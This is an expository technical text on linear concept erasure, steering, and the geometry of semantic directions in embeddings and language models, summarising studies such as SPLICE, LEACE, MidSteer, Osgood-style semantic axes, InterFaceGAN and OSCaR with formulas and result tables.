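Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to limit this damage with a method called SPLICE. It adds a second condition to the first:

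PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy

Here z is the concept to erase and y is the one to protect. The eraser must remove z and leave the covariance between the representation and y unchanged. Among all matrices that do both, SPLICE uses the one with the smallest mean squared change. Its projection is also oblique, and its range contains Σ_xy.

The following table compares three erasers on the beard example. It gives the beard and necktie coordinates after each edit, measured from the average portrait.

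| Eraser | Portrait with one unit of beard only | Portrait with one unit of necktie only | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 0.30, −0.35 | −0.59, 0.70 | 2.34 |
| LEACE | 0, −0.5 | 0, 1 | 1.85 |
| SPLICE | −0.33, −0.67 | 0.67, 1.33 | 2.47 |

LEACE leaves the necktie-only portrait unchanged. SPLICE increases its necktie by a third and adds two thirds of a unit of beard, because the second condition requires it to preserve the covariance with the necktie label. Neckties tend to appear with beards in the photographs, so this covariance is 0.5a₁ + a₂, which includes some of the beard vector. A new linear classifier can't use the added beard, because it is uncorrelated with the real one. But a later layer that already uses b₁ to detect beards would measure two thirds of a unit of beard in this portrait, even though the man is clean-shaven.

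SPLICE also moves the portraits further than LEACE. With one concept to erase and one to protect, its mean squared change is 1/(1 − ρ²) times that of LEACE, where ρ is the cosine between δ and Σ_xy after whitening. In the example, ρ equals the correlation between the two concepts, 0.5, so the factor is 1.33. If the two whitened vectors point in the same direction, the conditions contradict each other, because P can't both delete a vector and leave it unchanged. The theorem behind SPLICE assumes this doesn't happen.

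### When the choice of projection matters

All three erasers in the table leave the same information about each portrait, the necktie value minus half the beard value. They differ only in the direction and length of the vector that represents it. Holstege and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose two projections remove the same subspace, and someone trains a new linear classifier on the output of each, without a penalty on large weights. If the best fit is unique, both classifiers make the same predictions, because training adjusts the weights to compensate for any difference in direction or scale.

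The choice between orthogonal and oblique projection therefore matters if the rest of the network stays fixed, or if the new classifier has a penalty on large weights. Holstege and colleagues tested both situations.

For the penalised classifier, they used the biographies again, with a BERT model trained to recognise professors. They varied how often "professor" and "male" went together in the training set, erased gender, and measured accuracy on a test set where the two were unrelated. When 90 percent of professors in training were men and 90 percent of the others were women, the squared length of the covariance with "professor" fell to 7 percent of its original value under LEACE and to 0.1 percent under SAL, while SPLICE preserves it by construction. As the link between profession and gender grew stronger, SPLICE became more accurate than the other two, both overall and for the group with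 the lowest accuracy. This advantage disappeared when the penalty was very weak, as expected from the theorem. SPLICE also did better in a test on toxic comments in English, German and French, with language erased, when toxicity and language were strongly linked.

For the fixed network, they edited the last layer of Llama models completing sentences such as "The plumber wanted that" and measured the odds that the next word was "he" rather than "she". Some professions are male by stereotype, such as "plumber", and others by definition, such as "waiter" as opposed to "waitress". They wanted to remove the influence of the stereotype and keep that of the definition. The table shows the factor by which each additional unit of the stereotype score or the factual score multiplies the odds of "he", so a factor of 1 means no influence.

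| Model | Unedited (stereotype, fact) | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59, 15.7 | 0.80, 5.9 | 0.85, 12.1 | 0.79, 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84, 20.2 | 0.84, 4.8 | 0.88, 16.3 | 0.81, 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98, 19.0 | 0.87, 3.5 | 0.88, 7.7 | 0.82, 13.4 |

All three methods removed nearly all of the stereotype's influence and slightly reversed it. SAL weakened the influence of facts much more than LEACE did. SPLICE strengthened that influence in the Llama 2 models but weakened it in Llama 3, so preserving a covariance inside the network did not preserve the behaviour that depends on it. Editing the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B raised the factual factor to 78.2, about five times its original value. The beard example suggests how this can happen, since SPLICE increased the necktie there too.

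Holstege and colleagues demonstrated the amplification on the pixels of CelebA portraits. They used SPLICE to erase smiling while protecting eyeglasses, in a sample where the two labels agreed 90 percent of the time. SPLICE darkened the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lightened it for people without them, which makes glasses easier to detect but visibly changes the portraits.

The benefit depends on a strong link between the two concepts. On the full set of biographies, with 28 professions and no retraining, LEACE and SPLICE both reached 81.1 percent accuracy, compared with 81.3 percent before the edit and 78.4 percent with SAL. The true-positive gap fell only from 14.2 to about 12 percentage points with either method. In a test where Llama models had to identify which of two people a pronoun referred to, SPLICE did best on two of three models. But its accuracy dropped as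 the researchers edited more layers, possibly because the method had to protect the covariances with 40 professions. The researchers acknowledge that they have no theory of when preserving the covariance should help.

### Replacing one concept with another

Gaintseva and colleagues extend LEACE from erasing concepts to replacing them. A simple way to reverse a concept is to subtract its component twice instead of once, which reflects the representation. The optimal affine version, LEACE-Switch, does the same with LEACE's oblique projection and reverses the sign of the covariance between the representation and the label.

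A reflection works in both directions, so an edit that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses. It also assumes that every image belongs to one of the two classes, which is false for a picture of a cow. MidSteer instead requires that the new representation have the same covariance with "horse" that the old one had with "motorcycle". For centred data and one pair of concepts, the solution is

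x + (δ₂ − δ₁) (δ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹x) / (δ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹δ₁)

where δ₁ belongs to the horse and δ₂ to the motorcycle. The formula measures how much horse there is with the same probe as LEACE, removes that amount of δ₁ and adds the same amount of δ₂. If the image contains no horse, the reading should be close to zero, so almost nothing changes. Setting δ₂ to zero gives LEACE again.

The researchers tested this on SDXL, a 2023 image generator, with 80 prompt templates and ten images per prompt. An automatic score measured how well each image matched the word "motorcycle". They also computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between the edited and unedited images, which is larger when the images change more.

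| Method | Motorcycle score, horse prompts | Motorcycle score, motorcycle prompts | FID, motorcycles | FID, cows | FID, legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 49.1 | 70.7 | – | – | – |
| Simple reflection | 69.5 | 52.9 | 212.4 | 42.7 | 24.6 |
| LEACE-Switch | 68.8 | 53.3 | 207.6 | 25.2 | 28.2 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 12.7 | 23.9 | 27.2 |

All three methods turned horses into motorcycles about equally well, but only MidSteer left existing motorcycles alone. Most of the improvement for cows came from using the covariance of the data, which LEACE-Switch already does. Pictures of pigs and dogs followed the same pattern, but legislators changed slightly more with the oblique methods than with the simple reflection. LEACE-Switch also adjusts for the mean, which the simple reflection does not, so the comparison again doesn't isolate the effect of the projection.

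Results were less clear for abstract concepts. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the edit was meant to replace toxicity with helpfulness. At the highest strength, MidSteer lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, while LEACE-Switch lowered it to 0.346 and the simple reflection did not lower it. With the simple reflection, the average score for answers about unrelated topics also fell from 8.46 to 3.11 on a ten-point scale, while it was 8.48 with MidSteer. But MidSteer did not increase helpfulness, which stayed at 0.117.

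When the researchers replaced violence with peace in SDXL, MidSteer again suppressed violence most, lowering its score from 99.6 to 6.0 at the highest strength, 5. At that strength, the simple reflection got a slightly higher peace score (96.5 against 94.0) and changed the images less, with an FID of 122.2 against 134.6. But the two methods' strength settings aren't directly comparable, because a complete switch corresponds to a setting of 1 for MidSteer and 2 for the reflection. At a strength of 3, MidSteer had a lower violence score (12.5 against 20.8) and a lower FID (101.5 against 122.2) than the reflection at 5, though its peace score was also lower (90.5 against 96.5).

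### What an erased representation can still reveal

Equal means do not hide a concept from non-linear classifiers. Suppose that after erasure, half the bearded portraits lie at −2 along some axis and half at 2, while all other portraits lie at 0. Both classes have a mean of 0, but a classifier that squares the value separates them perfectly.

Even a simple threshold may predict the concept, because the theorem covers only convex losses and the error rate is not convex. Suppose three quarters of the bearded portraits lie at −1 and the rest at 3, while three quarters of the other portraits lie at 1 and the rest at −3. Both means are 0 again, so logistic regression would give the axis a weight of 0. But labelling every negative value "bearded" would be right 75 percent of the time.

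The later layers of a network are non-linear and could use such patterns. Belrose and colleagues discuss this risk but did not test whether non-linear classifiers could recover the erased concepts. They point out that earlier non-linear erasers, which rely on a particular kernel (a fixed formula for how similar two representations are), failed to generalise to other kernels. They conjecture that hiding a concept from every non-linear classifier without damaging the representation is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

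In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the language model itself to measure what remains after a concept is erased. They used LEACE to find the subspace for a concept, such as whether a verb is singular or plural, and split each representation into a part inside that subspace and a part at right angles to it. They then combined parts from different texts, which removes any correlation between the two parts. Finally, they measured how much each part revealed about the form of the next word.

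If the subspace contained the whole concept, removing it would eliminate all information about the concept. On average over several concepts in GPT-2 and Llama 2 models, removal eliminated only 64 percent of this information, and the subspace alone preserved 50 percent. For singular and plural verbs, removal eliminated 78 percent in GPT-2 and 76 percent in Llama 2, but for one concept from restaurant reviews it eliminated only 29 percent.

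Guerner and colleagues can't tell whether the models encode part of each concept non-linearly or whether LEACE chose the wrong subspace because the concept was correlated with something else in the data. They illustrate the second problem with an invented language in which "walk" appears only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The model stores the choice of verb on one axis and grammatical number on a perpendicular axis. Removing the number axis is the right edit, but the verb still completely determines the number, so the edit would fail a test for any remaining information about number. The only projection that passes the test sends every representation to zero, which also erases the choice of verb.

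## Comparing angles between directions with human ratings and with steering spillover

Human ratings provide independent evidence of whether two directions built from words overlap because of the fitting or because of the concepts, which the angle alone can't show. Psychologists have measured which qualities people associate with one another since the 1950s. If a model's directions for "soft" and "kind" overlap about as much as people's ratings of softness and kindness correlate, random error is unlikely to explain the overlap.

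### The semantic differential

The psychologist Charles Osgood asked people to rate words on scales between two opposites, such as whether "dictator" is closer to "smooth" or to "rough". This method, the semantic differential, gives each word a profile of ratings. Ratings on different scales are often strongly correlated. For example, people tend to rate soft things as kind and strong things as large.

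Principal components analysis (PCA) finds the few weighted sums of scales that account for most of the variance in such ratings. Osgood found that three were usually enough: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Surveys in many other countries produced the same three.

The result depends on the choice of scales. When Osgood and his colleagues chose scales for their unrelated meanings, the three components accounted for a fairly small part of the variance. Osgood later concluded that the method mainly captures how people feel about a thing and misses much of what the word refers to.

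### Connotations in word embeddings

The idea of recovering such ratings from word vectors came partly from sociology. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) built a gender dimension by averaging differences such as man − woman, he − she and him − her, and built class and race dimensions the same way. A word's position on a dimension is the dot product of its vector with that direction, after scaling both to length 1. For comparison, 398 Americans rated 59 items, including steak, jazz and various occupations, from 0 to 100 on each dimension.

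In the final version of the study, published in 2019, positions in embeddings trained on Google News correlated with ratings at 0.88 for gender, 0.75 for race and 0.58 for class. With embeddings trained on books, the correlation for race was only 0.27. The books had been converted to lower case, which left fewer usable word pairs, and "black" minus "white" also measures colour. The number of pairs also affected the affluence dimension, which had an average correlation of about 0.2 with class ratings when built from a single pair. Adding pairs helped, but results with 10 pairs were close to those with 40.

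Kozlowski and colleagues also used the angle between two dimensions to measure how closely they are related. They argue that unrelated dimensions should be nearly orthogonal and that a departure from 90 degrees suggests a meaningful relationship. In the 2019 version, they tracked the angle between affluence and education in books from each decade of the twentieth century. The two were only weakly aligned in the 1900s, but by the 1990s education was the closest to affluence of all the dimensions they compared, including status and cultivation.

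Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, tested the method on a wider range of meanings, with 52 comparisons that each paired a category with a feature, such as animals with size or sports with danger. They used 300-dimensional GloVe embeddings and collected ratings from 25 people per comparison. To get the direction for size, they averaged the nine differences between each of "large", "big" and "huge" and each of "small", "little" and "tiny".

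The median correlation with the ratings was 0.47, but correlations varied widely. The correlation was 0.94 for first names by gender, −0.12 for professions by indoor or outdoor work, and −0.15 for cities by cost. The ratings were very reliable (a median of 0.94 between random halves of the raters), and reliability was only loosely related to success, so disagreement among the raters doesn't explain the failures. Extreme cases such as whales and mice accounted for only part of the fit. In the 32 statistically significant comparisons, removing the ten most extreme items lowered the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47.

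Subtracting the opposite turned out to be essential. When Grand and colleagues used only one end of the scale, such as the average of "large", "big" and "huge", the median correlation fell to 0.06. A little algebra suggests why. Let m be the average of the vectors for "big" and "small", and d their difference. The dot product of a word x with "big" is then

x · big = x · m + ½ (x · d)

The first term measures how much x resembles size adjectives in general, which has little to do with how big x is. Subtracting "small" removes that term. But subtraction removes only what the two ends share, so any other difference between the words at the two ends remains in d.

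### The token embeddings of Gemma 3

Language models also have fixed word vectors, which an embedding matrix assigns to tokens before context has any effect. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, examined these vectors in Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The human data came from a recent survey of 1,750 Americans that repeated a 1958 semantic differential survey with the same 360 words. The researchers kept 28 scales and the 301 words that are single tokens in the models.

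They built each direction from ten antonym pairs. Correlations between the words' scores and the human ratings ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales. They then tested whether scales that are correlated in human ratings are also related in the model. The 28 scales form 378 pairs, and for each pair they had the correlation between the two sets of human ratings. The table shows how well three measurements from the 12-billion-parameter model matched those correlations.

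| Measurement for each pair of scales | Correlation with the human pattern |
|---|---|
| Correlation of scores over the 301 words | 0.82 |
| Correlation of scores over the whole vocabulary | 0.73 |
| Cosine between the two directions | 0.76 |

The last row is the most informative about angles, because the cosines don't depend on which words were in the survey. Many were below 0.05, and many others were between 0.1 and 0.3.

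Three components accounted for 40 to 55 percent of the variance in the scores, whereas three of 28 equally important components would account for 11 percent. The first was clearly evaluation. The second was closer to vividness than to potency, with "blank–colorful" and "bland–savory" as its main scales. The third was roughly activity.

The researchers also moved a word's embedding along one direction and then asked the model about another. For example, they might make "winter" more beautiful and then ask whether it is kind or cruel. Each move was 35 percent of the embedding's length, and they then rescaled the embedding to its original length. The more closely two directions aligned, the more a move along one changed the model's answers about the other. This change averaged about 10 percentage points for the most aligned pairs in the 1-billion-parameter model. The effects were smaller in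 the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models but followed the same pattern.

### The middle layers of Llama

Researchers usually steer a model in its middle layers, after it has combined each word with its context. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore repeated the comparison there, using layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. They used the same survey, this time with all 360 words and 32 scales. An average of 24 people rated each word on each scale. Most of the scales came from the 1958 survey, and the rest covered social qualities such as "free–unfree" and "equal–unequal".

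Each model direction, or semantic axis, was again the average of ten antonym differences. Scores along the axes correlated with the human ratings at more than 0.8 on the best scales and more than 0.3 on the worst. The match was slightly better in the smaller model. The cosines between axes closely followed the correlations between human scales in both Llama models and in two Qwen3 models.

The slight advantage of the smaller model applies only to its internal representations. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) prompted five language models to rate 766 words on ten dimensions and compared their ratings with those of 20 people. Larger models matched people's ratings better, although the improvement varied across dimensions. Model size accounted for only 16 percent of the variation in similarity, and five models are a small sample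 for establishing a trend.

PCA gave similar results to the survey. The first three components accounted for more than 70 percent of the variance in the words' scores. Kozlowski and Boutyline also applied PCA to the axes themselves, so that the result would not depend on the choice of words. The first three components accounted for over 45 percent of the variance in the 3B model and over 33 percent in the 70B model, compared with the 9.4 percent expected if the 32 axes were orthogonal.

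If all the axes have the same length, these shares imply a root-mean-square cosine of at least 0.22 in the smaller model and 0.15 in the larger one. Evenly spread random vectors would have typical cosines of only 0.02 and 0.01. Real representations aren't evenly spread, so axes built from randomly chosen words would be a fairer baseline, but there is no reason to expect them to reproduce the pattern in the human ratings.

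The first component corresponded closely to evaluation in both the survey and the models. The second and third components did not match well individually, but the two three-dimensional spaces aligned closely when the researchers allowed rotations within each. The models therefore seem to represent more of the human pattern than evaluation alone, but don't divide the rest neatly into potency and activity.

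### Why spillover should follow the cosine

Kozlowski and Boutyline used steering to test whether these overlaps affect a model's answers. For each word and scale, they asked the model which of two antonyms it associates more with the word, and supplied the start of its answer, for example "I find piano to be more". They then compared the probabilities of the two antonyms as the next word.

Let w be the representation at the word "piano", ‖w‖ its length, and f the steering axis scaled to length 1. The edit is

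w′ = w + 0.33‖w‖ f

The researchers made this edit only at the two places where the rated word appears in the prompt. Any effect therefore has to pass through the representation of the piano, so the edit can't simply force the model to output "beautiful".

The effect on another score at the same layer follows directly. If g is another axis of length 1, the score along g changes by

g · w′ − g · w = 0.33‖w‖ cos(f, g)

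Suppose the axes for "beautiful" and "soft" have a cosine of 0.3. Steering towards "beautiful" then raises the "beautiful" score by 0.33 times the length of w and the "soft" score by 0.1 times that length. This result is exact, but we can't infer the model's behaviour from it.

The answer depends on the remaining layers. For a small edit, we can approximate their effect by a straight line. Let r be the gradient of the log-odds of "soft" over "hard" with respect to w, which is the direction that raises those log-odds fastest. The first-order change is

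Δ log-odds ≈ 0.33‖w‖ (r · f)

If r points along the "soft" axis, so that r = kg for some sensitivity k, the change is proportional to the cosine. If r instead points along the dual vector of the "soft" axis, it is orthogonal to every other axis in the set, so steering towards "beautiful" has no first-order effect on the answer. We can't tell from the algebra alone which of these a later layer uses, but spillover gives some evidence.

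In both models, spillover was larger between pairs of axes with a higher cosine, and the sign of the cosine predicted the direction of the effect. We would expect this if the later layers use something close to the fitted axes, and it counts against their using the dual vectors.

Another possible explanation is that the fitted axes are mixtures, like the beard and necktie directions from the 1,000 portraits, which have a cosine of 0.66. Steering along that beard direction would add some necktie, and even a later layer that measured neckties perfectly would register it. The spillover would then be real, but caused by a badly fitted steering vector.

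The size of the effect could help distinguish these cases. If later layers use the fitted axis for "soft", steering towards "beautiful" should change the soft–hard answer by 0.3 times as much as steering towards "soft" does. In the portrait example, the corresponding ratio would be 0.375, well below the cosine of 0.66. The correlation Kozlowski and Boutyline calculated between spillover and cosine doesn't show whether the ratio equals the cosine. Dividing each spillover by the on-target effect for the same scale would be a stricter test.

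### Why less spillover need not mean more independence

Spillover was much smaller in Llama 3.1 70B than in the 3B model, but steering along an axis also had about a tenth as much effect on that axis's own scale. In the formula, a lower sensitivity k reduces both effects by the same factor, so smaller spillover alone doesn't show that the larger model separates the concepts better. If steering towards "soft" changes the soft–hard answer by 20 points in one model and 2 points in another, a cosine of 0.3 in both predicts spillovers of 6 and 0.6 points, although the concepts are equally entangled.

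Kozlowski and Boutyline also conclude that the larger model resists steering in general, but they don't establish why. The edit came halfway through the 70B model but only 30 percent of the way through the 3B model, so much of the information about the rated word may already have spread to other tokens in the 70B model. The axes may well overlap somewhat less in the larger model, since three components account for less of their variance, but that difference is far too small to explain a tenfold drop.

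Measuring effects as probabilities can also hide spillover. A small change in log-odds changes a probability p by about p(1 − p) times that amount. A change of 0.4 moves an answer at 50 percent by about 10 percentage points, but an answer at 99 percent by only about 0.4. Many of Qwen3 1.7B's answers started near 0 or 100 percent, and many spillovers looked close to zero. They no longer clustered there when measured in log-odds.

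### What else could produce the match

The match with human ratings makes random error an unlikely explanation, but it is consistent with at least three causes. Softness and kindness may be associated in the model as they are for people. The word lists used to define the axes may share evaluative content. Or both axes may partly reflect how common the words are.

Averaging keeps what the lists have in common. The average of ten antonym differences equals the average of the ten positive words minus the average of the ten negative words, so the axis includes anything that sets one group apart from the other. Suppose the specific meanings of two axes are orthogonal, but each axis also contains half a unit of "good" for every unit of its own meaning. The axes then have a cosine of 0.2, and steering along either one makes the word seem better, which may affect the answer on the other scale.

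Two lists can contain the same words. The 2019 word-embedding study prints the lists it used for the scales from 1958. "Frail" appears at the weak end of "strong–weak" and at the passive end of "passive–active", while "vigorous" appears at both the strong and the active ends. If all the different words in these two lists had orthogonal vectors of equal length, the shared words alone would give the axes a cosine of 0.125. The overlap partly reflects a real relation between weakness and passivity, which is why a thesaurus offers "frail" for both. But the researcher's choice of words has also built some of the association into the angle. Kozlowski and Boutyline don't print their lists, so readers can't check them for shared words.

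A single evaluation component could also account for much of the correlation between the model's cosines and the human pattern. Some scales run from good to bad, such as "kind–cruel", and others from bad to good, such as "foolish–wise". A model that represented only whether each word is good or bad would get the sign right for most pairs of scales, which could be enough to produce a high correlation. Comparing the ratings and the axes after removing the evaluation component from both would show how much of the match goes beyond it. The close alignment of the three-dimensional spaces suggests that some of the match would remain.

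Word frequency is harder to rule out. "Good" is a more common word than "bad", and if the favourable word in each pair is usually the more common one, many axes will include part of the direction from rare to common words. Park and colleagues saw this overlap in LLaMA-2. Kozlowski and Boutyline report no control for frequency. A simple control would be to choose antonyms that are about equally common.

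The steering test can't distinguish between these causes because it uses the same axes. It does show that the overlap affects the model's answers, which may be enough for predicting side effects.

### When removing the overlap would remove meaning

If two axes overlap because of repeated words or unequal frequencies, the overlap is an error, and the best remedy is to change the word lists and fit the axes again. Making the finished axes orthogonal would remove the error, but it would also remove any real association between the concepts.

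An experiment with Gemma 3 shows that separating directions can make their scores agree less with human ratings. When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the token embeddings, as Park and colleagues had done with unembeddings, the average correlation between the words' scores and the human ratings fell by about 20 percent. They conclude that the overlaps between directions carry meaning and that whitening distorts it. This is plausible, but whitening also magnifies the directions in which embeddings vary least, and some of these may be mostly noise. Computing coordinates for the 28 directions, without whitening the whole space, would test their explanation more directly.

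Separating two correlated directions can remove much of their meaning. Suppose people's ratings of words as kind and as good correlate at 0.8. The part of the kindness ratings that is uncorrelated with goodness then has a correlation of only √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with the full kindness ratings, so even a perfect measure of "kindness apart from goodness" would predict people's judgements of kindness rather poorly. The ordinary score, which includes the overlap, is the better choice for predicting those judgements.

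The separated quantity can still be the right one for a different question. In the 2019 study of books, words associated with education also tended to be associated with affluence. But in the first half of the twentieth century, among words equally associated with cultivation and refinement, those more associated with education were slightly less associated with affluence. Both associations were real features of how people wrote about education, and the second is the relevant one for asking how education related to affluence apart from cultivation.

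The same choice arises when monitoring a language model. Kozlowski and Boutyline suggest that "true–false", "good–bad" and "safe–dangerous" may lie largely in one small subspace, which could make these concepts easier to audit together. But a monitor that uses the "safe–dangerous" axis would then partly measure whether a text describes something bad. It might give a low danger score to a text that presents something dangerous as attractive, and removing the shared good–bad component could then make the monitor more useful.

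## Experiments that edit models with separated directions

The simplest way to change one concept without changing another is to subtract from the first concept's direction its component along the second's direction. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), an early study of this kind, used this subtraction to make computer-generated faces look older without making them look more male.

### Conditional edits of faces

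The image generators PGGAN and StyleGAN turn a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into a picture of a face. Shen and colleagues generated 500,000 faces and used a separate classifier to score them for age, gender, smile, pose and eyeglasses. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and trained a support vector machine on 70 percent of their latent codes. The support vector machine's weights, scaled to length 1, are the direction for that attribute. In PGGAN, the support vector machines correctly classified more than 95 percent of the remaining extreme faces and more than 75 percent of the faces with less extreme scores.

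If n₁ is the age direction and n₂ the gender direction, the "conditional" edit moves the code along

n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂) n₂

which is perpendicular to n₂. To hold several attributes fixed, one subtracts the projection of n₁ onto the span of all their directions. For two directions, the result is a shortened dual vector. In the beard example, a₁ − 0.6a₂ equals 0.64b₁. The edit therefore keeps the other score fixed, as the language-model method of Pan and colleagues does, and lets the other coordinate change.

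This is the right choice because the labels describe the generated image. The gender direction estimates how the gender of the face depends on the latent code, so moving perpendicular to it should not change the gender, as long as that dependence is roughly linear. PGGAN's latent codes also vary equally in all directions, without correlations, so the cosine between two directions equals the correlation between their scores. Shen and colleagues found much the same pattern in the training photographs, the generated faces and the cosines: age, gender and eyeglasses were correlated, while pose and smile were almost independent of the other attributes.

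The evidence for the conditional edits is mostly pictures. With the original directions, ageing a face could also make it male, and adding eyeglasses changed both age and gender. With the projected directions, these side effects largely disappeared in the published examples, although in one example the hair blended into the background.

Editing along the projected direction also takes a longer move to change the score by the same amount. In the beard example, raising the beard score by 1 takes a move of length 1 along a₁ but 1.25 along the projected direction. Shen and colleagues found that faces stop looking like the same person when the code moves too far. The more two directions overlap, the less an editor can change one attribute before this happens.

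StyleGAN first converts the latent code into a second, intermediate code. In that space, nearly all the fitted directions were already perpendicular, so there was almost nothing to subtract, yet age and eyeglasses remained entangled in the pictures. The intermediate codes vary more in some directions than in others, so perpendicular directions can still have correlated scores. Shen and colleagues also suspect that linear classifiers were not accurate enough there.

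The side effects weren't symmetric either. When Shen and colleagues re-scored 2,000 PGGAN faces after unprojected edits, adding eyeglasses raised the age score a lot, but ageing a face barely changed the eyeglasses score. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order, so it can't explain the difference. Perhaps a face's apparent age changes gradually, while eyeglasses appear only after the code has moved past some threshold.

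### Rotating word embeddings instead of deleting gender

Word embeddings associate many occupations with men or women, and researchers used to reduce this bias by deleting the gender direction from every word. *OSCaR* (Dev, Li and colleagues, 2020) shows that deletion can also remove legitimate gender information, such as the fact that a matriarch is a woman. The sentence "A matriarch sold a watch" implies "A woman sold a watch", and a model trained to recognise such implications from GloVe embeddings assigned this one a probability of 97 percent. After deletion, the probability fell to 16 percent, and the model instead classified the two sentences as unrelated.

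OSCaR keeps both gender and occupation but makes their directions perpendicular. It changes only the part of each embedding that lies in the plane containing the two directions, v₁ and v₂. A vector along v₁ stays fixed, and a vector along v₂ rotates until it is perpendicular to v₁. Vectors between them rotate by an amount proportional to their angle from v₁. Beyond v₂, the rotation gradually shrinks, reaching zero at the direction opposite v₁.

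Suppose v₁ and v₂ are 53 degrees apart. Measured from v₁, a word halfway between them moves from 27 to 45 degrees, a word along v₂ moves from 53 to 90 degrees, and a word already at 90 degrees moves to 116 degrees. If v₁ is the gender direction, the correction gives that last word a gender component it didn't have before, with a cosine of −0.44 within the plane. The method can therefore introduce an association for some words while removing it for others.

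The result also depends on which direction stays fixed, much as the result of Gram–Schmidt depends on the order of the vectors. Dev and colleagues kept the occupation direction fixed in their experiments and rotated the direction from "she" to "he".

Dev and colleagues designed tests for both bias and lost information. One uses about 1.9 million sentence pairs in which gender should make no difference, such as a doctor buying a bagel and a woman buying a bagel. Two others use about 47,000 pairs each, in which gender determines the answer. For example, a sentence about a lady buying a bagel implies one about a woman buying a bagel and contradicts one about a man buying a bagel. They conclude that OSCaR reduces bias about as well as deletion and preserves more legitimate information about gender.

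*VERB* (2021), a tool for visualising such corrections, notes that OSCaR makes the two concepts orthogonal as a whole, but that people may still find associations between individual words. The occupation direction is the first principal component of a list of occupations, so it represents what varies most across the list. A particular occupation can still lean towards men or women in the other dimensions, which OSCaR does not change.

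### A word hidden in a steering vector

A concept's direction can also overlap with the direction for a single word. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, looked for a vector that makes language models explain things by analogy. The vector is the difference between a model's average representation of prompts that ask for an analogy and that of prompts that ask for a technical explanation. Adding it to Gemma-2-9B at a strength of 1 raised a combined rating of analogy quality, fluency and relevance from 3.22 to 3.94 out of 5. Asking for an analogy instead scored 4.54. At a strength of 2, the model kept repeating the word "imagine".

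Explanations by analogy often start with "Imagine", and the vector had a component along that word's unembedding, which determines how likely the model is to produce the word. This component accounted for 10.27 percent of the vector's norm in Gemma and 7.68 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. If these are shares of its length, the cosine between the vector and the unembedding in Gemma is about 0.10, six times what is typical for random vectors in 3,584 dimensions. Each layer of these models adds its result to the representation instead of replacing it, so the overlap can persist to the output, where it raises the score of "imagine" in proportion to the steering strength.

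Xu subtracted the vector's projections onto the unembeddings of "Imagine" and related words. The table shows how often "imagine" appeared in the output at a strength of 2.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Cleaned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0–2 | 37–40 | 3–6 |
| Llama | 0–1 | 4 | 1 |

Xu reports these results as reductions of 92 percent in Gemma and 75 percent in Llama, though the Llama figure reflects a drop from only four occurrences to one. Cleaning removed 1 to 5 percent of the vector's length. At strengths of 0.5 to 1, where steering worked best in Gemma, the two vectors performed about equally well, so cleaning mainly helps when steering is too strong.

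At strengths of 3 and above, even the cleaned vector could get the model stuck on "Okay" or "picture" instead of "Imagine". In the main test, which used the cleaned vector for all 300 prompts, the Gemma models still got much worse at strengths of 1.5 and above. The overlap with "Imagine" therefore explains the repetition of that word, but not all the damage from strong steering.

The formula in Xu's appendix may also subtract too much. It projects the vector onto each word separately and subtracts all the projections, which gives a result perpendicular to every word only if the words' directions are perpendicular to each other. In the beard example, the portrait (2.6, 0.8) has scores of 2.6 and 2.2, and the formula changes them to −1.32 and −1.56 instead of 0. Projecting onto the span of all the directions, as Shen and colleagues do, avoids the error.

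### Training directions with a penalty on their overlap

Subtraction requires a decision about which direction to keep and which to change. Erogullari and colleagues adjust all the directions at once by minimising

L = L_fit + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The rows of C are the learned directions, so CCᵀ is their Gram matrix, and ‖·‖² sums the squared entries. For two unit-length directions with cosine c, the penalty is 2c². L_fit is the error of the usual regression of the representations on the labels, and α balances the two terms. Another weight, β, can strengthen or weaken the penalty for chosen pairs.

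The balance also depends on how common each concept is. With the other directions held fixed, L_fit grows with the squared distance from the original regression solution, multiplied by the variance of the label. Turning the direction for a concept found in 5 percent of portraits therefore raises L_fit only about a fifth as much as the same change for a concept found in half of them, so the directions for rare concepts turn more.

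Erogullari and colleagues tested the method on two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18. They trained each one separately on CelebA and on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds in which they made each beak type appear with a particular tail type 70 percent of the time. They measured how well the directions detected their concepts by AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it. After 300 passes over the data, the directions were perpendicular or nearly so in all four combinations of classifier and dataset. In most runs, the average AUROC rose at first, then declined and settled slightly below its initial value.

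They also varied α from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ for VGG16 on CelebA. Values between 10⁻⁴ and 1 gave perpendicular directions and a slightly higher average AUROC than no penalty. With much larger values, AUROC fell sharply, because the directions became perpendicular without representing the concepts well.

The insertion test moved portraits along the necktie direction inside an image generator. The original direction added moustaches and eyeglasses along with a necktie, while the new one added a necktie and changed little else. The comparison consists of example pictures, with no count of how often each attribute appeared.

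### Concepts that really do overlap

Forcing directions apart may distort concepts that are related by meaning. For example, CelebA has separate labels for "Goatee" and "No Beard", but a person with a goatee has a beard. If an edit adds a goatee to a beardless face and leaves the "No Beard" score unchanged, either that score or the goatee reading must be wrong.

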